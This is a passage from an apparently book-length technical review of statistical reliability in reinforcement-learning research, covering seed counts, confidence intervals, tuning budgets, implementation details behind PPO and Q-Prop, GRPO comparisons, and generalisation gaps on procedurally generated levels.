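Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran a much larger experiment that does give an idea of how often. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits a method to two to three hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. Researchers rescale each game's scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, average the runs for each game, and usually report the median over the games. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs per game.

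Agarwal and colleagues trained five published methods 100 times each on every game. This let them repeatedly draw a few runs from the hundred, as if each draw were a separate paper's results, and see how much the median varied. The uncertainty in the median was still substantial with 50 runs, although many researchers believed that 20 or 30 were enough.

They also compared a method called SPR with itself. Even with 100 runs on each side, the two medians could differ by as much as 20%. They then artificially raised the scores on one side by a known amount. It took 25 runs to detect an improvement of 25%, and 100 runs to detect one of 10%.

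The median's expected value also depends on the number of runs. For SPR, going from five runs to a hundred shifts the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over another method, DrQ. Comparing one method's median over five runs with another's over twenty is therefore slightly unfair, even if neither method had lucky runs.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs to detect the same improvement. They also recommend bootstrap confidence intervals. The bootstrap randomly redraws the runs for each game with replacement and recalculates the score, thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores forms the interval. These intervals were reliable with as few as ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

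When Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results, many claims looked weaker. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies, most methods did not consistently rank above the methods they were reported to beat. For Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels, the researchers estimated the chance that a new method would outscore the older one on a randomly chosen game. For several published improvements this chance was only 50% to 70%, where 50% means no difference. A method called UCB-DrAC had a 40% to 50% chance of beating PLR, the method it was reported to improve on.

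A probability of 60% can still reflect a real improvement, because this measure ignores the size of the difference and a slightly better method will often score lower in a single comparison. These results show that the evidence for many claims was thin, but not how many of them were false.

### Tuning

A method that was tuned harder than its rivals keeps that advantage however many seeds are run. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied the hyperparameters of PPO, SAC and DQN one at a time on several simple tasks and simulated robots, which gave 126 combinations of hyperparameter, method and task. The worst value they tried performed within one standard deviation of the best in only seven of these combinations. Many papers tune only two or three hyperparameters, but the others can also decide whether a method works.

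They also tested whether settings that work on some seeds work on others. One task was Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. Each step adds one point to the score and an episode lasts at most 500 steps, so lower scores are better and 500 means failure. The table shows PPO's average score on the seeds used for tuning and on new seeds. DEHB is an automatic tool that tries many settings in short runs and gives longer runs to the promising ones. The alternative tries settings at random.

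| Seeds used for tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random settings, tuning seeds | Random settings, new seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

Eimer and colleagues emphasise that the best settings DEHB found did more than four times worse on new seeds. They attribute this to overfitting to the tuning seeds, which is a reasonable explanation for one or three seeds but not for five. If a successful run has a cost of about 79 and a failed one 500, an average cost of 465 means that only about 8% of runs succeeded. The chance of all five tuning seeds succeeding is then $0.083^5$, or about one in 250,000, and DEHB's budget was equivalent to only ten full training runs. Something other than the seeds probably differed between tuning and testing, perhaps the length of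 the runs.

The columns for random settings are more believable. With one tuning seed, the cost rose from 78 to 137 on new seeds, but with three it rose only from 88 to 99. This suggests that tuning on a single seed is risky and that a few more seeds remove much of the risk, at least on an easy task. However, on Pendulum, also an easy task, five tuning seeds gave worse results on new seeds than three did, so adding seeds does not consistently help.

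Papers rarely report their tuning seeds. Eimer and colleagues warn that if researchers score a new method on the seeds they used to tune it and older methods on fresh seeds, the new method can look better even if it is not. They recommend that researchers use separate seeds for tuning and testing, give every method the same tuning budget, and report in full how they chose the settings.

The published settings for IDAAC, a method designed for Procgen, came from 810 tuning runs. Eimer and colleagues used DEHB to tune the same method on three of the games with 64 runs. Without any change to the algorithm, the new settings ranked slightly better than the published ones, with an average rank of 1.0 against 1.3. If more tuning can improve a method that already had 810 runs, a baseline that a rival research group ran on default settings may have much more room to improve.

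### Older methods that catch up

The Atari 100k study has an example of an older method overtaking a newer one. Rainbow, from 2017, combines several improvements to DQN, and data-efficient Rainbow (DER) is a version with settings suited to short training. In the published scores, a newer method called CURL did better than DER.

The two papers had scored their methods differently. The usual practice is to report performance at the end of training, but the CURL paper used a maximum over several evaluations, which favors lucky results. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the way the CURL paper had scored CURL, DER came out far above CURL's published result. When they scored both methods at the end of training, with 100 runs each, DER was again better. Changing the scoring made a bigger difference than changing the method. The difference in scoring also explained much of the lead that a third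 method, SUNRISE, had over DER.

On the full Atari benchmark, too, where methods train on 200 million frames per game, some of the apparent progress from DQN to its successor C51 seems to have come from the optimiser. Researchers had regarded C51 as substantially better, but when DQN used the Adam optimiser instead of its original one, its confidence interval overlapped considerably with that of C51. This overlap does not prove that the two methods are equally good, and the intervals came from only five runs per game.

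### Nine additions to PPO

Two implementations of the same method can differ in score as much as two different methods do. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network. The code from 2015 averaged 1,939, a second codebase averaged 834, and code released in 2017 averaged 205. On Hopper, however, the 2017 code scored highest.

PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah in the same experiment. A researcher could have reported that PPO beats TRPO by about 2,000 points or by about 260, depending on which implementation of TRPO they used. With five runs per method, a lead of 260 is well within the random variation.

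Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined why PPO does better than TRPO. Both methods try to stop an update from changing the policy too much. TRPO does this with an explicit limit on the average change. PPO looks at the ratio $\rho$ between the new and old probability of each action, and maximises

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

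where $A$ estimates how much better the action was than usual. If the action was good, increasing its probability beyond $1+\varepsilon$ times the old value brings no further benefit. Researchers widely credited this clipping with PPO's success.

The standard PPO code also contained nine additions that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all. One rescales the observations, as ARS does. Others rescale or cap the rewards, change the network's initial weights, or lower the step size during training. None of them depends on clipping, so Engstrom and colleagues could add most of them to TRPO and remove them from PPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each average reward in this table.

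| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Hopper, PPO scored 470 points higher than TRPO. Putting the additions into TRPO gained 423 points, and switching from that version to PPO gained another 47. In the other order, switching from TRPO to PPO without the additions gained 99 points, and then putting the additions in gained 371. The additions therefore account for about 80% to 90% of the lead, depending on the order.

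The split is less clear on Walker2d because it depends heavily on whether the additions or the switch from TRPO to PPO is counted first. The additions account for about half of PPO's lead if they are counted first. If they are counted second, they account for slightly more than all of it, because PPO without them did a little worse than TRPO. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beat PPO by 224 points.

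Engstrom and colleagues say that the choice between PPO and TRPO makes no significant difference when both methods have the additions or neither does. Their own results contradict this on two tasks. With the additions, PPO was better on Walker2d and TRPO was better on Humanoid, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. TRPO also had a tuning advantage, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of additions but took PPO's from the standard code. The Humanoid result deserves little weight because the policies scored about 1,000, far less than a policy earns by standing still.

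They also removed the clipping from PPO and searched for the best combination of additions to use without it. This version beat PPO without additions on all three tasks and matched full PPO on Humanoid. It scored 425 points less than full PPO on Walker2d, so clipping may still help there. In another test, PPO's ratios $\rho$ regularly went beyond the limits that clipping is meant to enforce. This happens because $\rho$ equals 1 at the start of each update, where clipping has no effect, so the first step can move the policy too far.

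Anyone who downloaded PPO's code got better results, but it would be a mistake to conclude that clipping was responsible and to design the next method around clipping.

### An unadvertised change in Q-Prop

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem across a whole line of research. Policy-gradient methods are noisy because the reward after an action depends on much besides the action. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward in the current state. Several papers proposed baselines that also depend on the action, and reported large improvements.

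With such a baseline $\phi(s,a)$, the estimated direction of improvement is

$$\left(\hat A - \phi(s,a)\right)\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_a\left[\phi(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\hat A$ estimates how good the action $a$ was, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives that action in state $s$. On average, the second term adds back what the baseline removes from the first, so the baseline reduces noise without systematically changing the direction.

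Tucker and colleagues separated the noise into three parts, which come from the states the agent happens to visit, the action it takes, and everything that happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can only reduce the part from the action. On Humanoid, when they measured performance by the discounted reward, that part was small compared with the noise from later events. With a less noisy measure, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but the baselines that a network could learn did not.

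Tucker and colleagues then read the published code to find the source of the reported improvements. In Q-Prop, one of the best-known methods of this kind, the code divided the first term of the update by its standard deviation but not the second, which left the two unbalanced. They corrected this and ran both versions and TRPO with ten seeds on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The corrected version did about as well as TRPO, while the unbalanced version beat both. Q-Prop's gain came from the unbalanced update, which the paper hadn't described, rather than from the baseline it had proposed.

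Another paper had reported up to a million times less noise, but its comparison used a poorly trained estimate of future reward, and an ordinary baseline reduced the noise just as much. The code for a third method's robot experiments contained two serious errors, and the method's advantage in those experiments disappeared once Tucker and colleagues corrected them.

Their analysis also showed that the estimates of future reward ignored how much of the episode was left, even though an agent near the end has little time to collect more reward. A version that took the remaining time into account outperformed TRPO on all the tasks they tried, with five seeds. They stress that they could not have found any of this without the original researchers' published code.

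### Repeated runs of GRPO

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), subtitled "Pitfalls and Paths to Reproducibility", took up the same concern for language models. Chance enters their scores in an additional way, because the model samples its answers at random. Many papers report results on a single year of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year across its two papers. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem will get a score with a standard deviation of

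$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 9 \text{ percentage points}$$

if it answers each problem once. Averaging over many answers per problem shrinks this, but it does nothing about the differences between training runs.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) provides enough detail to separate these effects. GRPO gives every correct answer to a question the same score, so a common way of solving a problem gets more total credit than a rare one. The paper's variant, Cue-GRPO, sorts correct answers into groups using 27 textual cues, such as "substitute" or "Case 1", and gives more credit to answers in small groups. The aim is for the model to keep several ways of solving a problem, so that it is more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts.

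They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 maths problems, then had it answer each of 90 AIME problems 256 times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once. The main experiment used seed 42, and they later repeated the training with two other seeds.

| Seed | Pass@1, Cue-GRPO | Pass@1, GRPO | Lead | Pass@256, Cue-GRPO | Pass@256, GRPO | Lead |
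| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 8.6 | 7.6 | +1.0 | 52.2 | 47.8 | +4.4 |
| 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | −0.1 | 46.7 | 43.3 | +3.4 |
| 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | −0.5 | 46.7 | 44.4 | +2.3 |

In the main experiment, Cue-GRPO led at every number of attempts, and Cao and colleagues conclude that its gains at high numbers did not come "by sacrificing low-budget performance". On the other two seeds, the lead at pass@1 disappeared. The lead at pass@256 held on all three, though it was largest on seed 42.

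A confidence interval makes the contrast clearer. With three paired leads that have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval is

$$\bar d \pm 4.30\,\frac{s}{\sqrt 3}$$

The factor is 4.30 rather than 1.96 because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. For pass@1, the mean lead is 0.13 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.1. For pass@256, the mean lead is 3.4 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 6.0. Cue-GRPO could therefore be somewhat better or worse at pass@1, but the data favour it at pass@256.

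Even the second result depends on very few problems. The leads at pass@256 are four, three and two problems out of 90. On seed 42, Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO did not, and GRPO solved four that Cue-GRPO did not. Cue-GRPO gave only 12 correct answers in 2,048 attempts at those eight problems, so sampling again could easily have changed which of them counted as solved. Cao and colleagues also tested how many correct answers the two models gave to each problem and report $p = 0.049$. The test covers only the pair of models from seed 42, so we can't infer from it what would happen if the models were trained again.

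Cao and colleagues trained plain GRPO a second time, with seed 42, for experiments that removed parts of their method. The first model solved 41.7% of problems within 128 attempts, and the second solved 37.8%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that fixing the seed does not remove all randomness from training, because GPU calculations can vary slightly between runs. Some of the gap may also come from randomness in sampling the answers.

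This matters for the experiments that used the second model as their baseline. In one of them, Cao and colleagues put the correct answers into random groups, and the success rate, averaged over budgets from 1 to 128 attempts, still rose from 32.6% to 34.1%. But the first GRPO model had reached 35.0% on the same measure. Cao and colleagues advise against comparing scores across the two sets of experiments, which is sensible for judging methods. The gap between the two GRPO models still gives some indication of the noise, and at 2.4 points it is larger than the apparent 1.5-point benefit of random groups.

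Other work on GRPO variants has begun to include similar checks. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to GRPO that encourages variety among correct answers only. Fu, Lin and colleagues chose the term's strength on held-out validation problems and included training comparisons with three seeds. They report better average accuracy than GRPO for two model sizes, but mixed results across individual benchmarks for 32 attempts.

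### How many runs does a comparison need?

The answer depends on how much the runs vary and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. Suppose the true difference between two methods is $\delta$ and the runs of each have standard deviation $\sigma$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, each method needs about

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

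runs. In the experiments of Henderson and colleagues, PPO averaged 2,201 on HalfCheetah with a standard error of 323 over five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 720. Detecting an improvement of 50% would then take about 7 runs per method. An improvement of 25% would take about 27, and one of 10% about 170. The number of runs grows with the square of the precision, so halving the difference one hopes to detect makes the experiment four times as expensive.

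On Hopper, the same method averaged 2,790 with a standard error of only 62. The formula gives four runs as enough to detect a 10% improvement, but five or six would be safer because it slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small. A fixed rule such as "always use five seeds" therefore gives enough runs on one task but far too few on another.

Five runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the rewards are normally distributed, reliably detecting a 10% improvement on HalfCheetah could take anywhere from about 60 to 1,400 runs. It is better to check the spread after the first runs and add more if necessary, though repeatedly testing for significance and stopping at the first significant result would again favour lucky results.

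Training a language model takes more compute per run, but doing enough runs is sometimes feasible. Judging by the spread of the three pass@1 leads, Cao and colleagues would need about 20 pairs of runs to detect a true lead of half a point. At the speeds they report, each pair takes about 22 hours on one graphics processor, so all 20 would take about 18 days.

### A gain that survived

Large improvements are much easier to establish, and some hold up well. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method that samples many answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. The task was to take a range of whole numbers, apply several filters and transformations, and give the count, sum or median of the result.

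Chaudhry guarded against most of the problems described above. He registered his predictions and his criterion for success before training, and used three seeds for each method. To make sure that GRPO didn't win through better tuning, he ran a 27-run search for the simpler method's settings and used a single published recipe for GRPO. (The recipe came from earlier work on the same kind of task, so GRPO may still have benefited from somebody else's tuning.)

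After training on problems that the base model sometimes solved, GRPO scored 77.8% on the test and the simpler method scored 66.9%. GRPO led by 12.0, 10.3 and 10.3 points on the three seeds, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 15.1. GRPO had sampled more answers in this comparison, but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of training problems, where both methods sampled the same number.

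Better formatting did not explain the gain either. The model scored 63.7% when Chaudhry rewarded it only for stating its answer clearly and 47.7% with random rewards, both below the untrained model's 67.3%. GRPO's answers were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a mistake. GRPO would still have led by at least six points even if every cut-off answer had been right for the simpler method and wrong for GRPO.

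The experiment covers one artificial task and one model. On a separate test with larger ranges and more steps than any training problem, GRPO's lead shrank to 3.0 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 8.5. The length limit cut off about a third of GRPO's answers on this test, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion about harder problems.

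## How do trained agents perform on levels they have not seen?

More seeds and fairer tuning make a comparison between methods more reliable, but they cannot show whether a trained policy works on levels it has never played. To find that out, researchers stop the training and run the finished policy on new levels. The drop in reward is called the generalisation gap. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

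$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[R_{\theta}(\pi)\right]$$

where $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ are the training levels and $R_\theta(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. The second term is an average over all the levels the game could produce, which researchers estimate from a sample that they kept out of training.

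A level generator makes it easy to test agents on levels they have not seen. It turns a number into a complete level, with its own layout, obstacles and colours, so researchers can train an agent on levels from one set of numbers and test it on levels from another. The policy is not trained on the test levels, though researchers can still use them to tune their methods.

### Mazes that agents memorised

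*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) uses small generated mazes in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The best possible reward is always 2.1. The paper compares a fully connected network with a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. The table gives the rewards on the simplest type of maze.

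| Training mazes | Training reward, both networks | New mazes, fully connected | New mazes, convolutional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Someone who saw only the training rewards would think that all eight results were equally perfect.

To measure how much the agents could memorise, Zhang and colleagues also made each object in the training mazes good or bad at random. An object kept its value each time its maze came up, but no general rule predicted the values, so an agent could only do well by remembering individual mazes. With 1,000 such mazes, both networks earned about 2.0 in training and slightly less than zero on new mazes.

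Robot control has the same problem, though sometimes a few training levels are enough to avoid it. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box whose position was set by a random seed. On 100 new seeds, the average reward was −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two, −53 after five and −50 after a hundred. They then made the task harder by putting five boxes in the scene and including in the policy's input which one was the target. Even with 100 training seeds, there was still a clear gap between performance on the training seeds and on new ones.

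They also tried networks that predicted the next state and reward alongside their usual outputs. With few training seeds, this widened the gap on the throwing task and produced one on a reaching task that had shown none. Mania, Guy and Recht had recommended more work on model-based methods. This result is limited evidence that such methods can overfit too, because adding predictions to an existing network is a weak form of model-based learning.

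### How many levels close the gap?

Performance on unseen levels depends on the game and the network. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far end. The researchers used PPO to train a small convolutional network, common in Atari research, and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

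| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With the deeper network, the gap between training and test scores falls below one point at 8,000 training levels. The small network still has a gap at 16,000. The small network's training score is highest with 100 levels, but that is also where it does worst on new levels, so a researcher who chose the training set by training score would choose the policy that generalizes worst.

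In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen levels closed only at around 100,000 training levels. Agents in these experiments practised on far more levels than a human player would need.

OpenAI later extended CoinRun into the 16 Procgen games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) found that agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on unseen ones. For regular use, the paper recommends training on 500 levels, or 200 in the easy version, which takes less compute and leaves a gap for better methods to reduce.

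They also tested what happens when the levels always come in the same order, roughly as in Atari games. The agent started each episode on the first level, moved on when it succeeded, and rarely got past the twentieth. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". Shuffling the levels showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This experiment doesn't prove that published Atari agents have the same weakness, but the scores that Atari papers usually report would not reveal it if they did.

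The MuJoCo locomotion tasks are an even more extreme case because each has only one level, so there are no unseen levels on which to measure a gap.

### Why added randomness can miss memorisation

Before generated levels became common, researchers often tried to prevent memorisation by adding randomness to the game. Without randomness, a long memorised sequence of button presses could score well. A program called Brute searched for such sequences without ever looking at the screen, and at one point it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. One way to add randomness is "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This ruins a memorised sequence, because every later button press then comes at the wrong moment.

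A neural-network policy can instead recognise a maze and memorise the right move from each position, so an unexpected step does little harm. Zhang and colleagues tested trained agents on their own training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Scores stayed high even for agents that did badly on new mazes. Adding the same randomness during training helped a little on new mazes, but agents could still memorise mazes with random rewards almost perfectly.

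On CoinRun, randomness during training was much more useful. Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, or gave PPO a larger bonus for varied actions. Either change improved results on new levels more than standard remedies from supervised learning, such as penalising large weights or covering parts of the image. They expected the benefit to differ a lot between games. Researchers need separate test levels to tell whether randomness helps in a particular game, because an agent may still score highly on noisy training levels by memorising them.

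### Timers and clouds

Agents can also overfit by relying on irrelevant parts of what they see. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, which rewards moving to the right. Their saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the agent's choice, showed that the timer in the corner and background objects such as clouds mattered. In a level that always unfolds in the same way, the timer indicates how far the character has got, and the clouds scroll past as it runs. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached a reward of 5,000 in training.

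Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on 11 new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these gains are unlikely to be due to luck. But rewards on new levels were still far below 5,000, so the scoreboard can account for only a small part of the problem.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why training doesn't remove such habits. Suppose the best action is always $2s$, where $s$ is the true state. The policy sees two numbers, $s$ and $cs$, where $c$ is 1 in the training level but can be −1 in others. It computes

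$$a = w_1 s + w_2\, c s$$

In the training level, every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ gives the best action. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero raises them equally and stops at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. With these weights, the action in a level where $c = -1$ is $s - s = 0$ in every state. Ignoring the second number would not have raised the training reward, which was already perfect. If training includes both kinds of level, only $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$ give the best action in both, so this failure does not occur.

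Song and colleagues proved that a gap must appear in a one-step version of their model. In their larger experiments, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant observations.

In these experiments, adding layers to a policy or making them wider often reduced the gap, even when the policy stayed linear overall. The small size of Mania, Guy and Recht's linear policies therefore does not necessarily protect them against this kind of overfitting, even though simple policies have less room for irrelevant details.

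### When the ranking changes

A change in which method scores best on the test levels matters most for a dispute about methods. If every method lost the same amount on new levels, the ranking by training score would still be correct.

Training scores often do not rank the methods. Song and colleagues trained 16 network designs on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen of them reached the maximum reward of 10.0 in training but scored between 3.0 and 6.5 on new levels. In the CoinRun table above, the deeper network leads by 1.3 points on 500 training levels but by almost 10 on new ones.

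Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the ranking of methods itself changed. They varied physical properties such as mass, friction and motor power in six control tasks, including Mountain Car and HalfCheetah. They tested two standard methods, PPO and the related A2C, alone and combined with each of two specialised methods. EPOpt trains mostly on the episodes that went worst, and RL² gives the policy a memory so that it can adapt to its current environment. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for four of the methods, averaged over the six tasks. Under "similar variations", training and testing used the same moderate range of properties, and under "unfamiliar variations", the test properties lay outside the training range.

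| Method | Standard task | Similar variations | Unfamiliar variations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |

A2C and PPO tie on the standard task, but A2C scores 15 points higher on unfamiliar variations. That difference is reliable, because the standard deviations on those variations were only about 2 and 3 points over five runs. EPOpt with PPO comes first on the standard task but falls behind A2C on unfamiliar variations. A2C's lead there is less certain, because it is only 4.5 points and the results for EPOpt varied by almost 6 points.

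Packer and colleagues conclude that the standard methods generalise better than the specialised ones. That conclusion is too broad, because EPOpt clearly improved on plain PPO on average. But EPOpt hardly learned anything when they combined it with A2C, and RL² was hard to train with either PPO or A2C. A paper that tested EPOpt only with PPO could have presented it as a general remedy, although its benefit depended on the algorithm it was combined with.

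The ranking of agents doesn't always change on new levels. In *Tape* (2026), a benchmark based on cellular automata, the rules of the simulated world change between training and testing. Success rates for seven agents fell by 30% to 42% on new rules, but their order stayed the same apart from ties. All seven succeeded less than 9% of the time even on familiar rules, so this is weak evidence that training scores can be trusted.

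### Gaps in recent work

Policies still overfit to their training environment. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO trained in a single fixed environment kept improving there, but its reward stayed low when mass, friction or gravity changed. Varying the environment during training consistently helped in that paper. In *Tape*, however, PPO with varied training did slightly worse than plain PPO.

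Researchers still use the Procgen split. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for instance, trains on the first 200 levels of each game and tests on later ones. But the gap between training and test performance is hard to interpret on its own, because a policy that has learned nothing also has no gap. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore compared trained policies with random play on the same levels.

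The result depended heavily on how the policy chose its actions. A PPO policy gives each action a probability, and the researcher can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. The table shows the average reward on new levels for four of the eight games, with the same trained networks in both columns.

| Game | Random play | Trained policy, actions drawn at random | Trained policy, most probable action |
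| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same network does five times as well as random play when it samples its actions, but worse than random play when it always takes the most probable one. This may be because, without some randomness to free it, the agent can get stuck repeating a useless move, but Keshari did not isolate the cause. Training also lasted only about a third of the length recommended for easy levels, which probably made the difference larger because the policies were less settled.

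In Heist, the policies scored 6.94 on their training levels after longer training, compared with 3.54 for random play, but they had not improved on new levels.

Keshari also read the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled actions from the policy's probabilities when testing policy-gradient agents. This makes them comparable in that respect, but nine of them did not explicitly choose this rule in their evaluation code. A new project that always took the most probable action could report a very different generalization gap with the same training.

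Agents can also be compared with a policy trained on the test level itself. In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 simulated buildings in which an agent controls the heating and cooling. For 100 test houses, they compared general policies, trained across many other houses, with specialists, each trained only on the house it would control. The specialists did substantially better in the typical house. Giving the general policy facts such as floor area and year of construction narrowed the difference, but with or without these facts, it controlled the temperature badly in a few houses.

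### Language models that practise on the test

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, made a similar comparison for language models, with questions in place of levels. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on the test questions themselves, then gave both the test. They call the relative difference the Oracle Performance Gap:

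$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

$P_{\text{test}}$ is the accuracy of the copy trained on the test questions, and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the accuracy of the copy that was not. The table gives both for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO. HeadQA tests healthcare knowledge, and the other benchmarks test maths.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
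| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Training on the test questions gave almost no advantage. The gap ranged from −0.8% to 1.1% across these models and a smaller one, and it stayed small in further experiments with another model family, another reinforcement-learning method and other kinds of question.

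A test on new questions is supposed to distinguish a model that has learned a general skill from one that has only adapted to its training questions. Chen and colleagues argue that a plain split into training and test questions can no longer do this, and they suspect that the two sets are too similar. If a model gains nothing from seeing the test questions beforehand, their novelty does not make the test harder, so a good score is weak evidence of generalisation.

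A more favourable explanation is that the gap is small because there was little policy overfitting to measure. The copy trained on the MATH test still got 26% of it wrong, so GRPO had not memorised the answers, whereas the maze agents had reached perfect scores by memory. GRPO may mostly have strengthened skills the model already had, as the random-guessing experiments of Gan and Isola suggest, and almost any set of questions might do that. Training on a tenth of the MATH training questions gave a score of 73.6%.

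The result is also weaker evidence about comparisons between methods than Chen and colleagues suggest, because it shows only what GRPO can reach with their settings. If a new method scored 80% on MATH after training on the ordinary training questions, the benchmark would still show a difference between it and GRPO.

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates written solutions, is weaker than it looks. The gap for supervised fine-tuning ranged from 5% to 36%, but the 7-billion-weight model scored only 64.2% on MATH after supervised training on the test questions, which is worse than before any fine-tuning. A method that harms the model this much is a poor reference for how large the gap should be. The HeadQA scores listed for supervised training on the test are also identical to those listed for the original models, at both model sizes, which looks like a copying error.

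Tests that change the questions give more convincing evidence. Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, each less similar to the training set than the last. The 7-billion-weight model scored 7.3 points higher than the original on the most similar group, 6.5, 5.0 and 1.3 points higher on the next three, and 2.5 points lower on the least similar. That last drop is only two problems out of 80, but the smaller model showed the same steady decline.

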